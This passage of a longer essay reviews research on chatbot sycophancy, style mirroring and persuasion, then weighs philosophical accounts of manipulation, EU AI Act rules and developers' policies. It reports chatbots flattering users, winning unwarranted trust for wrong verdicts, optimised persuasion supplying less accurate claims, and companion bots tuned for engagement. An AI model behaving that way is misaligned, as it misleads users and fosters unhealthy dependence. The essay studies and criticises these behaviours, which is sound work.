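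People also trusted the supportive chatbot more. In the live chats, they trusted its ability 8% more and its integrity 9% more, and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. In the imagined disputes, people put more trust in the chatbot whose verdict most Reddit users would have called wrong. If the Reddit users' judgment is a fair standard, that extra trust was unwarranted.

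The comparison exaggerates the effect of support alone. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same name, one chatbot in the live chats was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference must come from the chatbot that condemned its users, much as some of the apparent benefit of mimicry came from confederates who sat still. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and say that people often took neutral replies as support.

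*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports an experiment comparing an ordinary chatbot with two sycophantic versions and an "objective" one. The ordinary chatbot had the highest average trust rating, 4.26, so sycophancy did not visibly increase trust. The objective chatbot was trusted less, averaging 3.73. Participants' confidence in their opinions fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective chatbot and 3.6% of those with the ordinary one. Such a drop may be a benefit if they had been too sure of themselves. Ordinary chatbots are already somewhat sycophantic, so the ordinary version was not a truly neutral baseline.

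*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) comes closer to testing undue trust because it measured whether people's beliefs were correct. Novices took a quiz before and after using a chatbot to solve problems. More of their wrong beliefs became neutral or correct with the less sycophantic chatbot (p = .005). The p-value is too low, though, because the test treated 576 beliefs as independent even though each person supplied many of them.

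Cheng and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence on whether a chatbot's tone affects its users. In their first experiment, half the replies sounded like a close friend and half sounded machine-like. Tone did not significantly change how strongly people believed they were right or how willing they were to repair the conflict. With about 400 people per tone, the experiment could reliably detect differences of about 0.2 standard deviations, so any effect of tone was probably small.

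Tone did affect how people saw the chatbot. When the tone was warm, the supportive reply had a smaller advantage in how much people trusted the chatbot's integrity. Jain and colleagues cite a similar result by Sun and Wang, who found that agreeable behavior increased trust when the model was less friendly. However, being warm or friendly is different from mirroring the user.

### Flattery during an argument

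Sycophancy seemed to have much less influence on opinions when people discussed a political question aloud. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in Britain to rate feminism from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far). Most then spoke with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes, while a control group recorded their own views without a chatbot. The researchers either assigned the model no stance or instructed it to maintain one of the two positions, but they did not tell it to persuade. Participants then answered the question again.

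| GPT-4o's assigned stance | Shift in opinion compared with the control group | Conversations rated sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| Not far enough | −0.96 | 87.4% |
| None | −0.37 | 98.2% |
| Too far | +0.38 | 86.9% |

All three shifts were statistically significant. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated the transcripts for sycophancy, which Frantzi and colleagues defined as reinforcing the user's opinion while avoiding any real challenge to it. They found no association between sycophancy and opinion change (estimated difference of −0.05 points, p = .839). But after sycophantic conversations, users felt better, felt more aligned with the model, and found it more persuasive.

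Frantzi and colleagues' evidence does not firmly support their conclusion that sycophancy did not influence opinion change. They did not randomly assign sycophancy, and only about 40 of the 452 conversations lacked it. Their estimate is compatible with anything from a shift of about half a point toward "not far enough" to nearly half a point toward "too far". A shift of that size would be as large as the effect of assigning the model the "too far" stance.

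An average can also mislead because opposite changes cancel out. If sycophancy strengthens whatever people already believe, it should push feminists one way and critics of feminism the other, leaving the average unchanged. Frantzi and colleagues tested whether the association between sycophancy and opinion change depended on people's starting views. They found no significant evidence that it did (p = .154), and the estimate was slightly in the direction of milder views.

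These results can both be true, because confirming a view is different from changing one. Cheng's participants were considering whether they had behaved well, and the chatbot gave a verdict on that question. A supportive verdict moved all of them toward thinking they were right. In the conversations about feminism, the model could praise users for a thoughtful point while arguing against it, and that kind of praise gives people no reason to change their minds about feminism.

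Confirmation can make people more certain without giving them evidence. Suppose the baker with the flat sourdough is 70% sure that the flour is to blame, so the odds are 7 to 3. The chatbot agrees, and the baker assumes it would be twice as likely to agree if the flour were the cause, so the odds become 14 to 3, or about 82%. But a sycophantic chatbot would have agreed in either case, so the baker should still be 70% sure. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a game in which players try to discover a rule. It predicts that feedback confirming their guesses will raise their confidence more than disconfirming feedback, even among players who never find the rule.

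The model's arguments are a more likely explanation for the changes of opinion about feminism. It introduced new evidence in 98% of conversations where it argued "not far enough" and 88% of those where it argued "too far". It also responded to the reasons given by 82.7% of users who disagreed with "not far enough", but only 24.5% of those who disagreed with "too far". Yet users rated the two about equally persuasive, so their ratings poorly reflected how much their opinions had changed.

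A chatbot that copies a user's "lol" while disagreeing about the flour is similar to GPT-4o praising someone it is arguing against. The mirroring may make the conversation more pleasant, but it doesn't give the user another reason to believe the answer. Mirroring is therefore less likely to have a large effect on beliefs, though it could still have a small one.

### Signaling similarity

A chatbot can also signal that it shares or understands the user's outlook. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *I understand your perspective*, studied how often language models do this when they argue. The study used political and social posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their views and publicly credit any comment that changes their mind. Three models wrote replies to the same posts, and software classified the social signals in each text, such as sharing knowledge,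 offering support, expressing trust or pointing out similarity.

Nearly all the models' replies expressed trust in the other person, often using the phrase in the paper's title. Trust was among the rarest signals in the human comments that changed someone's mind. Compared with unsuccessful comments, those comments had 84% higher odds of sharing knowledge and 58% higher odds of pointing out similarity. The models used both signals less than the successful human writers did.

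Successful human comments also tended to repeat some kinds of appeal from the post they answered, for example by pointing out similarity when the post had done so. GPT-3.5 did this even more than the successful human comments when the appeal involved support, knowledge or similarity. This is the part of the study closest to mirroring, but it concerns the kind of appeal a writer makes rather than vocabulary or punctuation. The human results are also correlational, and people who repeat a post's kind of appeal may simply have read the post more carefully.

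Dönmez and Falenska then showed crowdworkers 100 pairs of replies. Each pair had one comment that had changed the poster's mind and one written by GPT-3.5. In 83 pairs, most workers thought GPT-3.5's reply was more likely to change the poster's mind. The workers were guessing about someone else's opinion, so this shows that GPT-3.5's replies seemed persuasive. Nobody measured whether those replies changed any minds. All three models are also several generations old now.

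### Tailoring compared with information

Instead of mirroring a person, a model can adapt its message by using facts about them to choose its arguments. Salvi and colleagues tested this in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), in which 900 people debated either a human or GPT-4 online. Some opponents received basic information about the person they were debating, such as age, education and political affiliation. With this information, GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human in 64% of the debates where the two were not equally persuasive. Without it, GPT-4's persuasiveness did not differ significantly from a human's.

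Marusich and colleagues note that personalization often makes messages more persuasive, but they also cite a 2024 study by Hackenburg and Margetts in which single messages targeted at individuals were no more persuasive than general ones.

The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) by Hackenburg and colleagues, tested 19 models on 707 political issues in three experiments with almost 77,000 people. Training the models to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Personalization mattered much less. The best methods worked largely by getting the models to supply more information, but they also tended to make that information less accurate. A user persuaded by many partly false claims has trusted the model too much, even if it doesn't mirror their style.

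Answering the reasons a person gives for a belief is different from tailoring a message to their traits, though the two are easy to confuse. In a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, GPT-4 Turbo discussed conspiracy theories with people who believed them, and participants' belief in them fell by about 20%. Dönmez and Falenska describe these conversations as both personalized and based on evidence. A chatbot has to respond to what a person believes to give a relevant rebuttal, but it doesn't have to copy how they write.

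Information therefore seems to matter more than tailoring to personal traits. If knowing someone's age and politics makes an argument only slightly more persuasive, copying their punctuation probably adds little too. This is only an educated guess, because none of these experiments matched a chatbot's style to the user's. Mirroring might also work differently, by making people less inclined to question an answer.

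### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have isolated the effect of style mirroring on whether people accept right and wrong answers. Brandt and Wang varied how a chatbot adapted its style but measured people's impressions of it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* varied agreement but not style. An experiment on mirroring would vary only the style and keep the facts and the degree of agreement the same.

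Researchers could collect a sample of each participant's writing and prepare a set of answers, half of them wrong. A model would rewrite the answers in the participant's style, a previous participant's style or a fixed neutral style. The second version is a control, like the replayed head movements in the virtual-reality experiments. Across all participants, it would contain about as much slang, warmth and brevity as the first, so any difference in how often participants accept the answers should come from the match itself. The neutral version would help to show whether a match increases acceptance or a mismatch reduces it.

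Researchers would need to check that rewriting the answers doesn't change how certain they sound. If "this is probably wrong" became "nah thats wrong lol", the answer would sound more certain as well as more casual, and people might accept it because of the added certainty. Researchers should also record whether participants check the answers, and ask at the end whether they noticed the chatbot copying them.

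The experiment would have to be large. To detect a rise from 40% to 45% in how often users accept wrong answers, with the usual 80% power, researchers would need about 1,530 responses to wrong answers for each version. If each participant saw three wrong answers, that would be at least 510 people per version, and somewhat more because one person's responses tend to be alike. Yazan and colleagues had about a fifth as many for each of their two styles.

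## Is mirroring a form of manipulation?

An experiment could show that mirroring makes people accept more wrong answers without showing that it manipulates them. A clearer typeface might have the same effect, and few people would call that manipulative. Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives people reasons to weigh, and from coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. They disagree about what else it involves, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) reviews more than a dozen proposals.

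Much depends on which proposal one accepts, as five cases show:

- A friend picks up another friend's gestures and phrases without knowing it.
- A waiter repeats each order word for word because the restaurant trained him to.
- A negotiator copies the other side's mannerisms to win their trust.
- A chatbot matches the user's tone so that the user can follow its answers easily.
- A companion chatbot writes like its user because its developer found that this kept people talking.

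### Four accounts of manipulation

Perhaps the most natural idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Most people would call it manipulation if a subliminal message could make someone buy a soft drink without thinking. Mimicry looks similar because people rarely notice it, but they still deliberate. The seller in the gas-station negotiation had to decide whether to mention his sailing trip, however much he had come to trust the buyer. Taken literally, this account implies that none of the five cases is manipulation. It also excludes nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, which people commonly call manipulation.

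A looser version counts any non-rational influence as manipulation, which covers too much. Dressing smartly for a job interview gives the employer almost no information about what the applicant is like day to day, but it would be odd to call it manipulation. The friend would also count as a manipulator. Jason Hanna's view, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, avoids some of these results by requiring the influence to be intentional and to make the target's deliberation worse.

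In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) argues that manipulation need not interfere with anyone's reasoning. Suppose a man plans to tell a woman an enormous lie in two months. To win her trust, he spends those months giving her sensible advice and making true claims that she can easily check. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. She had good reasons for everything she came to believe, including that he was honest with her. Gorin thinks the man was manipulating her all along, and that she would be right to say so if she later read his journal.

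Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, sees manipulation as an attempt to lead someone astray by making them fall short of one of the standards people have for their own mental states. Beliefs should be true, attention should go to what is relevant, desires should fit what a person thinks there is most reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation. In one of Noggle's examples, Hansel sulks because Gretel wants Lebanese food and he wants Chinese. He tells no lies, and she already knows what he wants, but he is trying to make his wishes count for more than they should on an evening when it is her turn to choose.

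On this account, whether copying is manipulative depends on what the copier wants the other person to believe or feel, and whether the copier thinks it is warranted. A negotiator who deserves trust and copies to get it is trying to produce a belief he considers true, so he is not manipulating anyone. Gorin's example counts against that verdict, because the man with the journal also gave the woman only beliefs that he considered true for as long as he was there.

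Charm is another difficulty because it doesn't obviously trick anyone, yet the first manipulative tactic on the encyclopedia's list is charming people into wanting to please. Tanner and colleagues explained their sales results in much this way. Noggle (2025), in *Manipulation*, includes flattery and charm offensives among everyday forms of manipulation. His newer theory is that manipulation works by inducing a mistake, which may be a faulty belief or feeling, or a choice against the person's better judgment. Someone who thinks the cheese straws are overpriced but buys them to please a likable presenter has chosen against their better judgment.

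Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. It works by exploiting weaknesses in how people make decisions. Covert mimicry fits this description better than most everyday tactics.

But some manipulation is quite open. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk discusses the example of a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York and keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She knows what he is doing, but she still feels guilty and cancels the trip. Klenk also imagines an online marketer who is about to turn 30 and knows exactly why she keeps seeing advertisements for baby products. The advertisements still make her doubt her decision not to have children.

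Klenk's second objection is that this definition makes manipulation depend on how alert the victim is. In Bailenson and Yee's experiment, eight students noticed that a virtual character was copying them. If manipulation must be hidden, the character could have manipulated the other students it copied but not those eight, although the program treated them all alike. One could call the eight cases failed attempts. Klenk replies that an act is manipulative because of what the manipulator does, and that the hidden-influence view invites people to blame victims for not paying attention.

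Klenk proposes that manipulators choose a method of influence without caring whether it shows people any reason to do what the manipulators want. He first called this carelessness, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he explains that he now prefers "indifference", because "careless" suggests someone lazy rather than a schemer. Gorin has defended a related view, that manipulation deliberately fails to track reasons. To apply Klenk's view to mirroring, one asks whether the person mirroring would have done so even if it gave the other person no reasons at all.

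Most sellers and many parents would have to answer yes, so this definition covers much of ordinary life. Klenk accepts that and says manipulation is often permissible. He can therefore keep the definition, but calling something manipulative no longer shows that anything is wrong with it.

### Where the verdicts differ

| | Non-rational influence | Trickery | Hidden influence | Indifference to reasons |
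|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | Yes | No | No, if manipulation must be intentional | No |
| Waiter | No | No | No | Only if the training was for tips |
| Negotiator | Yes | Only if he does not deserve the trust | Yes | Yes |
| Chatbot matching tone for clarity | No | No | No | No |
| Companion chatbot | Yes | Yes, if it aims to keep users longer than they think wise | Yes, if users cannot easily learn of the tuning | Yes |

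A chatbot that matches tone in order to be understood is not manipulative under any of these accounts of manipulation, but a companion chatbot can be manipulative under all of them. The accounts differ mostly over people who mirror others.

The hardest case is an honest negotiator who copies his partner's gestures. His partner's trust turns out to be correct, so under the trickery account he isn't manipulating anyone. But a dishonest negotiator can copy gestures just as easily. If 80% of each group copy their partners, being copied gives a partner no information about which kind they have met. The honest negotiator's method of winning trust would have worked equally well if he were lying. That is a good reason to prefer Klenk's verdict here, even if the copying does no harm.

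The friend is less clearly innocent than the table suggests. Unconscious copying can serve a purpose, since people do more of it when they want to get on with someone. The philosopher Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. Joan makes them feel guilty but never consciously intends to, and Manne thinks she manipulates them anyway. The friend's copying at least gives a true impression if it comes from a real wish to be close.

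The person who mirrors and the person who decided on the mirroring can have different aims. A waiter may sincerely believe that he repeats orders to avoid mistakes, while his manager adopted the policy after seeing that it raised tips. Some philosophers hold that manipulation requires a hidden intention rather than a hidden influence. On their view, a policy adopted to raise tips could count as manipulation even though every customer hears the order repeated.

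### Whose intention counts?

A chatbot is in a similar position to the waiter, but it may have no intention of its own. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) separates incentives, intent, covertness and harm, four ingredients of manipulation that earlier definitions combine in different ways.

A system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases the system's reward during training. If users enjoy replies in their own style and the developer trains the model on their thumbs-up ratings, the model has an incentive to influence their feelings, though it may not act on that incentive. The model may also copy users' style because of its earlier training on ordinary documents.

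Carroll and colleagues note that earlier training can also teach a model to manipulate, since novels and web pages contain plenty of manipulation to imitate. They add that chatbots trained on human approval could use emojis to make manipulative appeals to people's emotions.

Under their definition, which requires no theory of machine minds, a system intends an effect if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behavior serves some objective. One sign would be that the system changes its behavior when the consequences change. To test for this, a developer could pair a companion chatbot with simulated users who stay longer when it does not copy them. If the chatbot kept copying, that would look like a habit left over from training, but if it switched to whatever kept those users talking, the copying would look more like a means to an end.

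Including intent in a definition of manipulation is difficult because nobody agrees on how to measure it or how much of it is enough. But a definition without intent could cover a system that, while trying out random behavior, does something covert and harmful once by accident, and it seems wrong to call that manipulation.

The period over which a developer optimizes also matters. A model trained to win approval for single replies has little opportunity to make anyone dependent on it, but one trained to maximize use over several weeks could gradually shift a person's habits through steps that might each look harmless. Companion chatbots are therefore more worrying than ordinary ones, even if both mirror their users equally closely.

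Philosophers have suggested several ways to deal with software that lacks intentions. One is to deny that manipulation requires intentions. Another is to say that only people manipulate and that software merely does something similar. A third is to ask whether the designers took enough care over how their system influences people. Marcia Baron's view of human manipulators supports the third, since she thinks that aiming to get one's way and being reckless about how is enough for manipulation. Cardiff University's *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age* warns that generative AI increases the risk that people who mean no harm will manipulate others unwittingly.

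The third option fits style mirroring best because engineers can say why they kept a feature and what they measured, even though they can rarely say what a model "wanted". GPT-4o's training could reward flattery without anyone at OpenAI intending it, so it is more useful to ask whether anyone checked that users approved because the answers were good. Carroll and colleagues likewise insist that talk of a system's intent does not relieve its designers of responsibility.

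### The case for courtesy

Adapting to the listener is a large part of speaking well. A doctor says "belly" to a child and "abdomen" to a colleague. A teacher who insists on technical terms that a student has never used is unhelpful and may be showing off. Spillner and Wenig's chatbot was likewise less tiring to use when it copied its users.

A chatbot cannot avoid having a style. A stiff paragraph in reply to "yo" also makes an impression, probably a worse one than a casual reply would. Formal prose comes naturally to some users and is a barrier to others, so a chatbot that always writes formally favors people who already write that way.

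Some philosophers go further and defend manipulation itself. Shlomo Cohen counts many small social kindnesses as manipulation, such as calming someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a conversation goes well. He calls manipulation a "social lubricant" and denies that it is typically bad. Sarah Buss argues that manipulation and deception are widespread and often valuable, and her main example is cultivating romantic love. If people rely on manipulation and deception to get along, it would be strange to require software to influence people only by rational means.

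These are good arguments for adapting to users, but they don't justify every reason for doing it. Defenders of nudges (small changes in how a choice is presented that steer people without forcing them) have also argued that since every presentation steers people somehow, steering them on purpose is not manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a man on a crowded subway train on his way to a job interview. He cannot help bumping into other passengers, but that does not entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes.

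Every reply must have some style, but that does not excuse choosing one because it makes people trust wrong answers or stay up until three in the morning. Courtesy from software may also lack the meaning it has between people. Someone who makes an effort to speak the way another person does shows some regard for that person, whereas a chatbot can produce the same wording whether or not the user matters to it or to its developer.

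### Would it survive disclosure?

One proposal for telling courtesy from manipulation is that influence is acceptable if it would survive disclosure. This could mean that the influence would still *work* after people learned about it, or that they would not *object* to it. The first is a poor test, because the father's guilt trip and the baby advertisements work even when people recognize them.

The second version works better. A waiter can say, "I repeat orders to get them right," and hardly anyone will mind. A chatbot can say that it uses the user's own words because they are easier to follow. The negotiator would have to say, "I have been copying your gestures so that you would trust me," and his partner would have good reason to be annoyed. The companion's developer would have to tell users that it chose this writing style because people who were exposed to it found it harder to leave.

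The content of the disclosure matters a great deal. Carroll and colleagues point out that people may not know how a system makes decisions, how its developer trained it, or even that they are dealing with a system, and that it is unclear which of these matters. "This chatbot adapts to your style" is true of both chatbots in the list of cases and would upset few users of either. To distinguish them, a company would have to disclose why it uses the adaptation and what it measured when deciding to keep it.

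Even then, the test can give wrong results. People may be uncomfortable learning about influence that was harmless. A friend who learns that she has been copying someone's laugh may feel embarrassed, and so may the person with the laugh, although neither has done anything wrong. People may also not object to influence that has already changed them. A lonely user who has come to depend on a companion chatbot might read the developer's full explanation and not mind.

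Asking people beforehand would help with that. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a social media company could ask users how much time they want to spend on its platform next month and have its software take the answer into account. A companion's developer could do the same. If users say they want half an hour a day and the mirroring version keeps them for two hours, it fails by their own standard. Users may answer carelessly, and a company that profits from the extra ninety minutes has a motive to ignore their answers. Still, a regulator or auditor could compare those answers with actual use, whereas a hypothetical disclosure gives them nothing to measure.

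### What European law prohibits

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, bans some manipulative systems. The ban, in Article 5(1)(a), has applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission issued guidelines the same month explaining how it interprets each element of the ban, though they do not bind the courts. A system must meet every element to be banned.

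The first element is the technique, which must be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. Mirroring is hardly subliminal when the user's message and the chatbot's reply are both on the screen. It could be purposefully manipulative, which the guidelines define as having a design or objective aim of influencing people in ways that undermine their free choice. A system can qualify without any human intending this, because it learned manipulative techniques from its training data or from gaming human feedback. The Commission's reading therefore avoids much of the philosophers' difficulty about intent.

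Next, the technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The person must also make a decision they would not otherwise have made, so liking a chatbot slightly more would not be enough. Finally, the result must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and can build up over time.

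The chatbot that matches tone for clarity does not meet the first element and probably meets none of the others. The companion chatbot comes closer, because its developer wants people to keep talking and some of them may neglect sleep, work or friends as a result. But a regulator would have to show that the mirroring impaired users' decisions, and no experiment has yet shown this. Mirroring is more likely to matter legally as part of a design that also flatters users and makes them feel guilty for leaving.

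A companion chatbot for children could face a separate ban in Article 5(1)(b), on exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. This ban requires distorted behavior and significant harm, but not a manipulative technique. Loneliness is not on the list, so the ban would cover a lonely adult only if they were also vulnerable for one of the listed reasons.

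The Commission proposed amendments to the Act in November 2025, mainly to delay its rules on high-risk systems. The proposal did not change the wording of the manipulation ban. Article 50 of the Act requires companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, but it does not require companies to tell people that the system mirrors them.

### Companion chatbots and developers' own rules

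Laws written for companion chatbots mostly require reminders and safety procedures. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human and to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, has similar rules and adds reminders for minors to take a break. An earlier draft of the California bill would also have restricted unpredictable rewards designed to keep people engaged, but legislators removed that restriction.

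Other proposals deal with emotional manipulation directly. Washington State's House Bill 2225, introduced in January 2026, targets "manipulative engagement techniques" used on minors, including excessive praise meant to build attachment and prompts to come back for emotional support. Draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 would bar human-like chatbots from using emotional traps to lead users into unreasonable decisions. Flattery fits these descriptions much better than copied punctuation, though mirroring could fall under the Chinese rules if it helped set such a trap.

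Developers' own rules cover more of everyday conversation than the law does. Besides its rules on tone and sycophancy, OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec forbids a model from steering users toward its own agenda, including by psychological manipulation. It also discourages behavior that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, lets Claude adapt its tone and style to the setting as long as its values and personality stay the same. Claude should not flatter people or try to increase engagement or reliance for its own sake. It may appeal to people's emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and it may not exploit psychological weaknesses.

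The constitution also contains a version of the disclosure test. If Claude is influencing someone in a way that it would not be comfortable revealing, or that the person would be upset to learn about, it should treat this as a warning sign of manipulation. Using the test as a warning sign is sensible, because as a strict rule it would flag some harmless influence and miss some manipulation. But a model can apply the test only to influence that it recognizes. If training has led a model to copy its users, the model may not know that it does so, and the developer would have to apply the test before releasing the model.
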